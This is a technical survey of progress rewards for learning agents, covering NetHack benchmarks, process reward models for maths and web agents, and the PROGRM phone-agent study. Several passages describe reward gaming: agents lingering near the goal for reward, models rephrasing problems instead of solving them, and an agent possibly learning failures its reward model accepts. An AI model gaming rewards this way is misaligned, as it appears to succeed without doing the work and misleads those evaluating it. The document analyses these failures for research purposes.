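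The code that GPT-4o wrote for the pick-and-place task, which Zhang and colleagues print as an example, contains at least two mistakes:

- While the robot is trying to grasp the object, the code measures the height of the hand instead of the object. Raising an empty hand near the object can therefore complete up to about 70% of the subtask.
- As the object approaches the goal, progress rises to almost 3. When it arrives, the code sets progress to 1, although all that remains is to let go.

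With the shaping formula, these mistakes don't change the best policy if the theorem's conditions hold, but they may slow learning. At γ = 0.99, for example, the drop from 3 to 1 gives the agent a shaping reward of about −2 just as it reaches the goal.

If the agent instead received its current progress as the reward, holding the object just short of the goal would earn almost 3 at every step, while putting it in place would earn only 1. Zhang and colleagues tried this kind of reward in an ablation, a test that removes one part of a method. The agents' total reward kept rising, but their success rate rose and then fell. The mistake in the printed code would produce this pattern, but an agent can also learn to wait near the goal when the progress function is correct, as in the corridor example.

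The method needs exact measurements and someone who knows the environment well enough to describe them. Zhang and colleagues did not test it outside robotics.

### BALROG's measure of progress in NetHack

Researchers also need a measure of progress to compare finished agents, and the game's score is a poor one. BALROG, a set of games for testing language models, instead uses the results of human games. According to its *NetHack Learning Environment* page, its designers recorded the dungeon and experience levels that people reached and whether they won, then calculated the chance of winning after reaching each level. An agent's progression is the higher of the percentages for its deepest dungeon level and its highest experience level. The starting position counts as 0% and winning as 100%.

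This percentage is the chance of winning for the people in the recordings, not for the agent. Someone who reaches level 5 and later wins has usually prepared for the monsters there. An agent that runs down the stairs and dies on arrival gets the same percentage, although its own chance of winning was almost zero. The measure also never falls, so an agent keeps the highest percentage it reaches.

Scoring progression as the higher of two percentages can give very different playthroughs similar scores. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) reports almost equal progression, 1.54% and 1.59%, for two versions of the same Llama model. One reached dungeon level 1.46 on average, and the other 2.48. The version that stayed shallower presumably got more of its progression from experience gained near the top of the dungeon.

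The scale is also coarse for weak players. In BALROG's early tests, OpenAI's o1-preview led with 1.57%, and GPT-4o averaged 0.37% with a standard error of 0.37. Each model played five games, and one score of 1.85% with four zeros would give GPT-4o's result. Part of the reason may be that the scale sets the start of the game at 0%. About 1.5% of the human games that Hambro and colleagues collected ended in a win, so a person's chance of winning is already above zero at the start, and the score could jump when a player gains the first level.

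### NetHack agents in 2026

Only humans had won NetHack as of April 2026, according to *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026). *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* (ICLR Blogposts) reports that no approach has made significant progress towards finishing the game, and attributes part of the difficulty to limits in the standard software on what agents can observe and do. Three recent lines of work have nevertheless got further, and none of them uses a learned progress function.

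Matthews and colleagues trained an agent mainly on the Scout reward, which it earns by uncovering new map squares. They prefer Scout to the score because each map is finite, so the agent eventually has to go deeper to earn more reward. It can uncover each square only once, so it also can't earn Scout reward by repeating a loop.

The agent has two parts: a controller trained to maximize Scout reward, and a second policy that chooses individual actions. The controller directs this policy by weighting five rewards, which are for exploring, going back up, finding better armour, eating and gaining experience. Each weight has three possible values, giving 243 combinations, and the controller can choose a new combination after 1 to 128 steps. The agent could therefore focus on food when it is hungry and then return to exploring.

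Over 40 billion steps, this agent earned more Scout reward than the alternatives, although it took about five billion steps to overtake them. Only this agent often reached both the Oracle and the Gnomish Mines, a side branch near the top of the dungeon. It found the entrance to another branch, Sokoban, about twice as often as the next best agent. To reach Sokoban, an agent has to go down past the entrance to the Mines and later take a staircase back up, which agents that only descend cannot learn to do.

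Matthews and colleagues conclude that the controller helps mainly by improving exploration. Changing how heavily it weights distant rewards had little effect, which suggests that planning further ahead is not the main benefit.

Cupiał and colleagues gave language models a library of 78 Python skills written by people, such as "explore" and "fight_melee". A model chooses a skill, and the code carries out the moves. The researchers hope that models will write missing skills themselves in future. The table uses BALROG's progression metric, so its results are comparable with o1-preview's 1.57% from 2024, except that the skills help the models.

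| Agent | Progression | Average deepest level |
|---|---|---|
| 14 language models, basic commands | 0.69% | 1.19 |
| 14 language models, skills | 1.98% | 2.88 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, basic commands, untrained | 0.29% | 1.17 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, basic commands, after reinforcement learning | 1.94% | 1.54 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, skills, untrained | 1.49% | 2.45 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, skills, after reinforcement learning | 4.36% | 5.51 |
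| Qwen-3.5-4B, skills, after imitation and reinforcement learning | 5.25% | 5.86 |

GPT-5, the strongest of the 14 models, reached level 4 in 84% of games with skills and 3% without them. Qwen-3.5-4B, a small model with about four billion parameters, received the change in the game's score as its reward during reinforcement learning. The skills make this reward easier to find, because one decision can move the hero across a whole level. The same number of decisions therefore covers more of the game with skills than with basic commands, so the comparison isn't between equal amounts of play.

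The skills don't cover every situation, so a model sometimes has to use basic commands. In one game, a guard wanted GPT-5 to drop its gold, which none of the skills could do. After several failed attempts, GPT-5 dropped the gold with basic commands, walked out and went back to exploring. Models with both skills and basic commands averaged 1.88%, nearly as much as with skills alone.

*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether leading models can improve between games without changing their parameters. The model plays ten games, reviews what happened, and can then edit the notes, strategies and Python tools it will have in later games. It repeats this process with new games for 40 rounds of revision.

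Claude Opus 5.5 raised its average score from about 2,000 in the first three sets of games to about 6,000 in the last five. One hero died while praying because the model had typed the commands one key at a time, so the model added a rule to pray only through its own control program. In a later game, prayer healed the hero.

The other five models improved much less or got worse. Claude Opus 5 rose from about 1,500 to 1,900, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from about 570 to 420. Sol had learned efficiently in board games under the same procedure. Claude Fable 5, which reached the highest level in those board games, was not included in the NetHack test.

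These are in-game scores, so they cannot be compared with the percentages in the table. Opus 5.5's final average was still below the 8,556 points that the hand-written AutoAscend averaged in Piterbarg and colleagues' tests, although the comparison is rough because the game settings differed.

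## Progress as a change in the chance of success, 2024 to 2025

BALROG rates a NetHack agent by how often people who got equally far went on to win. By the same idea, a single step makes progress if it raises the probability of eventual success. In 2024 and 2025, researchers built rewards on this definition, first for mathematics and then for agents that shop online or follow written instructions.

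This gain is the action's advantage, A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), if success earns a reward of 1, nothing else earns a reward, and there is no discounting. V^π(s) is then the probability that a policy π succeeds from state s, and Q^π(s, a) is the probability if it takes action a first. If the action always leads to the same next state s′, the gain is V^π(s′) − V^π(s). On a website, the same action can lead to different pages. Suppose pressing "search" leads to a list of flights nine times in ten, with a 50% chance of success from there, and otherwise to an error page, with a 20% chance. Q is 0.47 whichever page appears, so the agent isn't penalized for getting the error page.

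V already reflects how the policy usually acts, so an action that the policy always takes has an advantage of zero, even if the task requires it. For example, typing "Oslo" counts as no progress for an agent that always types it.

### Nearly finished, in the wrong account

Suppose the user wants the Oslo flight booked through a company account, but the browser is signed in to a personal one, and the airline doesn't transfer bookings. The agent fills in everything except the payment. It then corrects the mistake by switching to the company account, which clears the form. The probabilities below are invented.

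| Situation | Share completed | Chance of success, this agent | Chance of success, careful agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, wrong account | 0 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Only payment left, wrong account | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| Right account, empty form | 0 | 0.60 | 0.97 |

If progress is measured as the share of the task completed, filling in the form earns 0.8 and switching accounts loses 0.8, so the agent is penalised for the only action that can still lead to success. Using the chance of success instead, filling in the form loses 0.25 and switching accounts earns 0.55. The penalty for filling in the form arises because this agent rarely checks the account once it reaches the payment page.

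Adding "right account" to the list of parts would help only a little, since the form would still count as two-thirds complete. *ProCredit* (2026) defines progress as the fraction of automatic checks on the environment's state that pass, so a wrong change can lower it, but someone still has to write a check for each kind of mistake. The chance of success falls even after a mistake that nobody anticipated, provided that the final test of success catches it.

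The last column is for an agent that always reviews the account before paying. The mistake delays this agent but hardly lowers its chance of success. Both columns are correct, so a progress reward of this kind has to specify which agent will finish the task.

### Finishing the task many times over

Monte Carlo labelling estimates these probabilities by finishing the task many times from each point. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *Math-Shepherd* for mathematics problems with known answers. They split each solution into steps and had a language model finish it eight times from the end of each step. A step's soft label is the share of completions that reach the right answer. Its hard label is 1 if any of them does, and 0 otherwise. They labelled about 440,000 solutions and trained their reward model on the hard labels because these fitted more easily into standard language-model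 training.

Hard labels can mark a wrong step as correct because they require only one successful completion. A completer that succeeds 10% of the time will succeed at least once in eight attempts 57% of the time. Wang and colleagues judged 160 steps themselves and found that hard labels based on four completions per step matched their judgments 86% of the time. Agreement fell with more completions, probably because more wrong steps led to a right answer by luck.

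Soft labels are noisy, especially for measuring progress. If the true chance of success is 40%, eight completions give an estimate with a standard error of 17 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 24 points. Most steps in the flight-booking example changed the chance of success by less than 10 points. A model trained on many thousands of labels averages out some of this noise.

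The labels also depend on the completer. *Athena* (2025) compared two completers, again with eight completions per step. Hard labels of step correctness were right 78.2% of the time with the weaker completer and 83.4% with the stronger one. Keeping only the steps on which the two agreed raised accuracy to 94.1%. *SCAN* (2025) points out that a reward model trained on such labels learns the completer's chance of reaching the answer, which can differ from the step's correctness. A progress reward is defined as the change in that chance, so it necessarily depends on the completer.

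With 20 steps and eight completions per step, labelling one solution takes 160 partial runs. This is practical in mathematics, where many copies of the model can continue the same text at once and a computer can check the answers. Wang and colleagues call the computing cost a limitation, but say it is much lower than the cost of human labels.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a method that takes less compute, a binary search for the first wrong step. If no completion from the middle of a solution succeeds, the error is probably in the first half, and the search continues there. A 20-step solution needs about five starting points, or 40 partial runs. The search finds the first error but does not measure the chance of success after every step.

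Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with their reward model's score for each step as the reward. The model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 28.6% to 33.0%. Training with an outcome reward model instead raised it to 31.3%.

### Measuring progress with a prover

Setlur and colleagues argue for rewarding the change in the chance of success as well as its level. In their example, a search can keep only a few partial solutions. One step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising position, and another raises it by 0.20 from a poor one. If the first step still leads to the higher chance, a search that ranks by level alone will drop the second. Dropping it isn't obviously a mistake, but a search that always does so may end up with many variations of one approach.

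Setlur and colleagues call π, the policy in training, the base policy. Measuring progress with it adds no new information on average. A policy-gradient update already weights each action by Q^π(s, a), and subtracting V^π(s), like subtracting a potential, doesn't change the update's average direction. Adding α times the advantage, Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), therefore makes the average update 1 + α times as large without changing its direction.

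Setlur and colleagues instead measure progress with a second policy μ, called the prover, and score each step by

Q^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a)

The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. One way to make a stronger prover is to give the base policy K attempts and count a success if any is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. In the table, a useful step raises the base policy's chance of success from 5% to 15%. The figures for the weaker model are invented.

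| Prover | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much weaker model | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| The base policy | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Best of 10 attempts | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Best of 100 attempts | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.006 |

The weakest prover nearly always fails and the strongest nearly always succeeds, with or without the step, so neither gives a useful signal. The right strength depends on the problem. If the step had raised the base policy's chance of success from 60% to 80%, the chance that at least one of 10 attempts succeeds would rise by only about 0.01 percentage points.

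The prover must also be reasonably similar to the base policy. If it relies on a technique that the base policy can't use, it will reward steps that don't help the base policy succeed. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much an update improves the base policy. The bound rises as the prover's progress scores vary more between the base policy's possible actions, and falls when the two policies differ strongly in which actions work well for them.

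This resembles potential-based shaping with V^μ as the potential, except that Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own progress. If each step were also credited with all the progress after it, the sum would telescope to the final outcome minus V^μ(s), and the choice of prover would not affect the average update. Leaving out later progress lets the prover affect training but removes the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

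Models rewarded for the level, Q^μ, under strong provers learned to rephrase the question without solving it. A strong prover can still solve a rephrased problem, so each rephrasing earned a high reward, much as waiting near the goal did in the corridor example.

### What the prover gained

Setlur and colleagues tested the method on MATH using Google's Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. For each base policy, they estimated the chance of success at more than 300,000 points, using 20 completions per point. They trained reward models on these estimates and used the formula above to calculate the chances for best-of-K provers.

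Search with the combined score was more than 8% more accurate than generating complete solutions and picking one with an outcome reward model, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. For the 2B model, the best of 4 attempts made a better prover than the best of 2 or of 32. For the 27B model, the 9B model was a better prover than the 27B model.

In reinforcement learning, the 2B and 9B models became over 7% more accurate than with outcome rewards alone, and learned about six times as fast. Earlier work with automatically labelled process rewards had gained only 1% to 2%. The 2B model was the best prover for both, although both soon overtook it during training. Both models were small even for 2024. Setlur and colleagues also had no automatic way to choose a new prover as the base policy improved.

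In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured progress over longer stretches of reasoning. They split a model's reasoning at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". A stretch makes progress if it raises the model's chance of answering correctly when it has to stop and answer immediately. The prover is therefore the same model, made to answer early, and its completions take little compute.

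They trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. One model's average rose from 54.5% to 55.9%, compared with 55.0% when trained on outcome rewards alone. The other's rose from 44.9% to 47.1%, compared with 46.0%. These gains are small, but the method used tokens about 1.5 times as efficiently as outcome rewards.

### Why websites are harder to label

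Monte Carlo labelling on a website requires returning to the middle of a task. *WebOperator* (2025), a paper on search for web agents, describes earlier work that did this by resetting the site and replaying every action up to the chosen point. For a 20-step task, each of the 160 partial runs then takes about 20 actions, so labelling one attempt takes about 3,200. At one second per action, labelling 10,000 attempts would take about a year of machine time.

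Running many copies in parallel saves time, but each copy needs its own browser or simulated phone. *PROGRM* calls GUI simulators heavy and avoids restarts by labelling steps with the share of the task completed.

Replaying also assumes that the site will respond as it did before, but on a live site someone else may have bought the last cheap seat. *WebRollback* (2025) instead returns to an earlier web address, which is simpler but can't undo every change. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples of actions that can't be undone. On a real airline's site, every successful completion would buy another ticket.

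### AgentPRM

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, estimate the chance of success from complete attempts, without restarting any of them. Their reward model reads the task and the attempt so far, and gives each step a score Mₜ, which estimates Q for the agent that made the attempts. They call this score the step's promise, and the change from the previous score its progress. The loss has a term for each:

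loss = ½(Mₜ − Q̂ₜ)² + β((Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) − (Q̂ₜ − Q̂ₜ₋₁))²

Here Q̂ₜ is the label for step t, and β is 1. Suppose the labels for two steps are 0.4 and 0.8. One model predicts 0.5 and 0.9, and another predicts 0.5 and 0.7. Every prediction is off by 0.1, so the first term is the same for both models. But the first model predicts the correct gain of 0.4, while the second predicts a gain of 0.2, which adds 0.04 to its loss.

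Xi and colleagues illustrate why progress matters with an agent that has to leave the page where it will comment and log in before it can post. The example is a good argument against measuring how close the agent is to the right page. It is a weaker argument for adding progress to promise, because an accurate estimate of the chance of success would already account for the need to log in.

The labels come from temporal-difference learning, which corrects earlier estimates using later ones. The correction at step t is

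δₜ = rₜ + γMₜ − Mₜ₋₁

where rₜ is zero until the end of the attempt. Generalized advantage estimation then adds up the current and later corrections, with less weight on the later ones:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The label is Q̂ₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + Âₜ, and λ is 0.95. The last step's label is the actual outcome.

Suppose γ is 1, the model scores the first two steps at 0.3 and 0.4, and the attempt ends at step 3. In the usual form of this calculation, the outcome replaces the last estimate. If the attempt succeeds, the label for step 2 is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.97. If it fails, the label is 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.02.

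The label therefore depends mostly on the outcome of the attempt. The outcome's weight is 0.95 raised to the number of steps remaining, so it is at least 77% in an attempt of up to six steps. A useful step in a failed attempt still gets a low label, and the model has to learn from other attempts that the step was useful. Xi and colleagues collected 16 attempts per task for this purpose.

The same formulas imply that the labels of neighbouring steps differ by at most 0.05, since

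Q̂ₜ − Q̂ₜ₋₁ = (1 − λ)(Q̂ₜ − Mₜ₋₁)

The progress term therefore trains the model to change its score only slightly from step to step, even when a step makes a large difference. Removing the term made the results worse, but it may help more by steadying the scores than by measuring progress.

### Tests of AgentPRM

Xi and colleagues used three simulated environments. WebShop is a shopping site with 1.18 million products, where the agent can take up to six steps. In BabyAI, the agent follows written instructions in a grid world, and in TextCraft it makes Minecraft items from recipes. BabyAI and TextCraft each allow up to 20 steps.

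The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model. Supervised fine-tuning trained it on expert attempts, and rejection fine-tuning trained it on its own successful attempts. For the last three columns, a reward model guided a search that kept eight partial attempts and tried eight actions from each. The process value model used the outcome of the whole attempt as the label for every step. The figures are success rates, except those for BabyAI, which are average rewards out of 100.

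| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | Rejection fine-tuning | Outcome reward model | Process value model | AgentPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 46.0 | 48.0 | 57.0 | 54.5 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI | 67.4 | 64.5 | 83.7 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| TextCraft | 29.8 | 36.0 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 56.7 |

AgentPRM's lead over the process value model is large on WebShop and negligible on BabyAI. Each test had only 90 to 100 tasks, so the lead on TextCraft is less certain than it looks.

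Monte Carlo labelling with 16 completions per step used 1.9 times as many tokens as AgentPRM on WebShop and reached a success rate of 70.5%. On BabyAI it used 2.8 times as many tokens and scored 88.3. AgentPRM's saving is modest because it needs 16 complete attempts per task, while the Monte Carlo method started from one. On a real website, AgentPRM's more important advantage is that its labels don't require returning to an earlier step.

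The search, however, needs two copies of the environment when it keeps two actions from the same point, which is easy to arrange in a simulation but hard on a live site.

Xi and colleagues also used AgentPRM to train agents on BabyAI and TextCraft. Training was steadier and more effective than with the other reward models. But they used only the final step's score as the reward for the whole attempt, so this experiment did not test rewarding progress at each step.

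Oh and colleagues estimate the advantage without any labels. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the model's starting version, π_ref. If training finds the best possible policy π under this penalty, then

A(s, a) = β log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s))

By this measure, an action makes progress if training made the model more likely to choose it. Oh et al. used the measure to try to pick the best of eight attempts at tasks such as shopping and customer service. With Qwen3.5-9B, the chosen attempts succeeded 62.1% of the time on average across four benchmarks, compared with 54.7% for all attempts and 67.5% if the best attempt had always been chosen.

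The formula assumes that training has reached the best policy and that the starting version is available. Developers rarely release that version, so Oh and colleagues had to use the closest public one. They also chose how to combine the scores for each task, although using one method for all tasks still did better than the alternatives they compared it with. They used the scores to judge finished attempts, not to train an agent.

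## Labelling progress from a GUI agent's own trajectories, 2025

AgentPRM measures progress as a change in the chance of success. In May 2025, Danyang Zhang, Situo Zhang and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University returned to the simpler idea of progress as the share of a task completed. *PROGRM* describes how to label this progress without paying people to mark every step or restarting attempts from the middle. The method compares an agent's successful attempts at a task and treats the actions they have in common as progress. A model trained on these labels, called ProgRM, then rewards an agent as it learns to use a phone app.

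### Wasted steps

The naive label for step t of a T-step attempt is t/T, the fraction of steps taken so far. This suits recordings of skilled players, but ProgRM's recordings come from unskilled agents.

The tasks are set in the app of WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, and come from *Mobile-Env* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023), a test environment built by an overlapping team. When that team asked colleagues to try the tasks, most took no more than five steps. The successful attempts in ProgRM's training data average about 14 steps, although some contain filler the researchers added on purpose. If t/T were the label, most of the progress in a typical success would be credited to steps a person would not have needed.

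Failed attempts average 27 steps, and labelling step t of a T-step attempt as t/T gives the last step a label of 1, even if the agent never found the right article.

### Finding what the successes share

ProgRM's labels rely on the longest common subsequence (LCS) of two attempts. This is the longest list of actions that occurs in both in the same order, with other actions allowed in between. Exact matching would be too strict, since two agents rarely type a search in the same words. The researchers therefore give each pair of actions a matching weight:

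- 0 if the actions are of different types, such as a click and a scroll;
- the similarity of the two texts, as judged by a language model, if both actions type a search or both give an answer;
- 0.4 if both actions do nothing, because waiting for a page is sometimes necessary but is rarely what completes a task;
- 1 for any other pair of identical actions, and 0 if they differ.

The soft LCS of two attempts is the highest total weight that can be reached by matching their actions in order. Their similarity is the soft LCS divided by the length of the shorter attempt. Successful attempts at the same task go into one group if every pair has a similarity above 0.6, so different groups should correspond to different routes through the app.

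The recipe for each group is then a subsequence common to all its attempts. Comparing many attempts at once takes too much computation, so the algorithm finds the longest common subsequence of the first two, then of that result and the third, and so on.

To label a new attempt, the algorithm chooses the recipe that the attempt completes most fully, measured as the number of matched actions divided by the recipe's length. The matched actions are the key steps. A key step that matches position κ in a recipe of length L gets the label κ/L. Every other step takes the label of the most recent key step.

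### Two successes and a failure

Suppose the task is to find the article on baking lobster tails and give it a thumbs up. In this example, which uses invented actions, attempts A and B succeed, and attempt C fails because it ends with a thumbs down.

| Attempt | Action | t/T | Position in recipe | Progress label | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Searches "how to bake lobster tails" | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
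| A2 | Opens the article | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| A3 | Scrolls down | 0.75 | 3 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| A4 | Presses thumbs up | 1.00 | 4 | 1.00 | +0.25 |
| B1 | Searches "baking lobster tails" | 0.17 | 1 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| B2 | Opens a different article | 0.33 | | 0.25 | 0 |
| B3 | Goes back | 0.50 | | 0.25 | 0 |
| B4 | Opens the right article | 0.67 | 2 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| B5 | Scrolls down | 0.83 | 3 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
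| B6 | Presses thumbs up | 1.00 | 4 | 1.00 | +0.25 |
| C1 | Searches "lobster tails" | 0.17 | 1 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| C2 | Opens the right article | 0.33 | 2 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| C3 | Opens the author's page | 0.50 | | 0.50 | 0 |
| C4 | Goes back | 0.67 | | 0.50 | 0 |
| C5 | Scrolls down | 0.83 | 3 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| C6 | Presses thumbs down | 1.00 | | 0.75 | 0 |

If the searches in A and B have a text similarity of 0.9, the soft LCS is 0.9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.9. The shorter attempt has four steps, so the similarity is 3.9/4, or about 0.98, which puts A and B in the same group. Their recipe is to search, open the article, scroll down and press thumbs up. Attempt C matches three of these four actions.

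The labels handle the detours well. Opening the wrong article earns nothing in B, and C gets credit for everything it did before the wrong vote. But scrolling down counts for as much as finding the article, because both successful runs included it. The researchers list removing meaningless scrolling and waiting as work still to be done.

If only one successful attempt is available for a task, the whole attempt becomes the recipe and the labels are t/T again. The labels never fall, so an agent that opens the right article and then leaves it for good keeps its label of 0.50.

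A failed attempt can end with a label of 1 because the algorithm compares only actions, not screens. For example, an agent might search, open the wrong article, scroll down and press thumbs up there. If that press counts as the same click as position 4 in the recipe, the four labels are 0.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 1.

### From labels to a reward

ProgRM is a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a small network on top that outputs a number between 0 and 1. Its input is the task, the list of actions so far and a text version of the current screen. For a step with label p* and prediction p, the loss is

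−p* log p − (1 − p*) log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when the prediction p equals the label p*. With a label of 0.5, for example, predicting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and predicting 0.9 gives 1.20. If similar states have different labels in different attempts, the best prediction is the average of those labels.

In one example in *PROGRM*, the agent goes back after a search and the predicted progress falls, then recovers, although the labels can never fall. The prediction may fall because the agent then sees a screen that usually appears early in an attempt, when labels are low.

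The list of past actions helps when the screen alone is ambiguous, for example when it doesn't show whether the agent has already shared an article. The list also shows how many steps the agent has taken, like the NetHack turn counter that Bruce and colleagues had to hide. Counting steps is less useful for predicting ProgRM's labels, because wasted steps don't raise them.

In the main experiments, the history length k is 1, so the reward is the gain in predicted progress since the previous step.

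The agent trains with REINFORCE++, a version of REINFORCE that, like GRPO, needs no second model to estimate the value of each state. *PROGRM* describes no separate reward for success, so the agent is rewarded for succeeding only through the last rise in predicted progress. The partial-credit problem therefore applies here. Going by the labels and ignoring the discount, attempt C would receive three quarters as much reward as a success.

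Adding up per-step rewards loses much of their precision in crediting individual steps. REINFORCE-style methods often score each action by the sum of the rewards from that step on. Without a discount, A2 and B2 would both score 0.75, since both start at 0.25 and end at 1, even though one opens the right article and the other opens the wrong one.

The researchers use a discount factor of 0.9. If it applies once per step, the scores become 0.68 for A2 and 0.55 for B2. An ordinary reward of 1 for success, with the same discount, would give 0.81 and 0.66, which is the same ratio. So in successful attempts like these, the progress reward distinguishes good steps from wasted ones no better than an outcome reward would. It does better in failed attempts such as C, where finding the article scores 0.43 instead of 0.

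### The WikiHow experiment

In Mobile-Env, Zhang and colleagues saved 107,448 WikiHow pages so that every agent would see the same content. They wrote templates for sub-tasks such as searching for an article, opening it, bookmarking it or voting on it, and used a program to join these into longer tasks. The 150 tasks in their set average 2.68 sub-tasks. An agent receives a milestone reward for each sub-task it completes, and succeeds only if it completes the last one. The environment detects completion from the text and buttons on the screen, the phone's system log and the agent's answers.

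The ProgRM paper used 577 WikiHow tasks, 427 for training and 150 for testing. The tasks' milestones provided an unusual chance to check the algorithm by training one version of ProgRM on the self-made labels described above and another on environment labels. In the environment labels, the key steps are the ones that received a milestone reward, and each milestone counts for an equal share of the task.

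Agents using Qwen2.5-7B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini produced 7,725 trajectories. The researchers expanded these to 10,438, of which 5,729 were successes. They made extra failures by pairing one task's instruction with actions for another, or by taking random actions. They made extra successes by adding or removing actions with no lasting effect, such as scrolling down and back up. When the agents had never succeeded at a task, the researchers recorded a success by hand.

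The self-made labels therefore still depend on human work, because someone had to write the tests that determine which attempts succeeded. In Mobile-Env, these tests are in the same files as the milestones. The researchers expect ProgRM to be most valuable where nobody has prepared annotated tasks for training, but there the algorithm would need another way to recognise successes before it could extract any recipes.

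All the trained agents started from Qwen2.5-7B and first learned to imitate successful trajectories through supervised training. Some then went through reinforcement learning with an outcome reward model (ORM) or with ProgRM. Another method, GUI-R1, used no reward model and rewarded the agent for choosing the same action as a recorded success. The table shows numbers of tasks, calculated from the published percentages. Cross-page tasks involve moving between pages, and in-page tasks involve actions on an article's page, such as bookmarking or rating the article.

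| Agent | Cross-page (of 59) | In-page (of 51) | Question answering (of 40) | All (of 150) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 32 | 8 | 7 | 47 | 31.33% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained | 46 | 30 | 8 | 84 | 56.00% |
| Supervised training only | 37 | 43 | 4 | 84 | 56.00% |
| GUI-R1 | 37 | 44 | 6 | 87 | 58.00% |
| ORM | 43 | 40 | 5 | 88 | 58.67% |
| ProgRM, self-made labels | 41 | 42 | 6 | 89 | 59.33% |
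| ProgRM, environment labels | 43 | 45 | 5 | 93 | 62.00% |

These results are for a small language model from 2024 and are weak evidence of what phone agents can do now. In February 2026, *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* reported 100% on AndroidWorld, a different set of phone tasks.

### A lead of one task

The agent trained with self-made labels completed 89 tasks, and the one trained with the ORM completed 88. Excluding the question-answering tasks, each completed 83 of 110.

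With 150 tasks and a success rate of about 60%, the standard error of one agent's result is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 150) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points. For the difference between two independent results, it is about 5.7 points. The self-made labels led the ORM by 0.7 points, and the environment labels led it by 3.3. Even the 6-point gain from supervised training to ProgRM with environment labels is only about one standard error.

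This is somewhat too pessimistic, because all the agents attempted the same tasks and probably solved many of the same ones. But even if the agent trained with environment labels solved every task the ORM's agent solved, plus five more, two equally good agents would split five tasks five to nothing, in one direction or the other, about 6% of the time. The real split is probably less one-sided, which would make a five-task gap more likely to arise by chance.

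These figures also don't include the variation between training runs, since the paper gives one result for each method. Results can vary considerably even when the same trained agent is evaluated again. Shang and colleagues evaluated each of their trained agents three times on 140 desktop tasks, and the success rates had a standard deviation of about 5 points.

### The accuracy of the reward models

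The reward models themselves differ much more than the agents do:

| Measure | ORM | ProgRM, self-made labels | ProgRM, environment labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in judging success | 73.33% | 90.67% | 94.00% |
| Successes judged correctly | 81 of 88 | 86 of 89 | 86 of 93 |
| Failures mistaken for successes | 33 of 62 | 11 of 61 | 2 of 57 |
| The same failures as a share of all attempts | 22.00% | 7.33% | 1.33% |
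| Average error in progress at key steps | 0.171 | 0.126 | 0.036 |

But the three reward models do not seem to have judged the same attempts. The published percentages convert exactly into counts out of 150, and the number of true successes differs by model (88, 89 and 93). These counts match the numbers of tasks that the three trained agents completed, so each reward model apparently judged the test attempts of the agent it had helped to train.

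An agent trained with a reward model learns to get high scores from it, including scores the model gives by mistake. The ORM accepted 114 of its agent's 150 attempts, although only 88 had succeeded. The ORM may have been too lenient from the start, or its agent may have learned to fail in ways that the ORM accepts, which would be reward hacking. Having all three models judge the same attempts, including some from before reinforcement learning, would help distinguish these explanations.

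The last row of the table also favours the environment labels. The researchers measured error against a scale with the environment's milestones as the correct key steps and progress spaced evenly between them. The environment labels use this same scale, while the recipes divide the task differently.

In the lobster example, the milestones might be searching, opening the article and voting, with progress of 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The recipe gives these steps 0.25, 0.50 and 1. The average difference is 0.083, even though neither scale is wrong. So part of the 0.126 error for self-made labels may come from dividing the task differently.

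Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a poor replacement for ProgRM, a trained progress model. When Claude reasoned before answering, its average error was 0.177 and each judgment took 8.5 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds for ProgRM. Without reasoning, Claude's average error was 0.638.

### Why better labels helped so little

The results are so noisy that better labels may have helped more than the table suggests, or not at all. Treating the results as independent gives a 95% range of about −8 to +14 points for the environment labels' advantage over the ORM. But there are also reasons to expect a small gain.

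The outcome reward in this experiment was not very sparse. After supervised training, the agent already succeeded on 56% of the test tasks, so it could learn from plenty of both successes and failures. ELE, the NetHack method of Bruce and colleagues, also added little where rewards were frequent.

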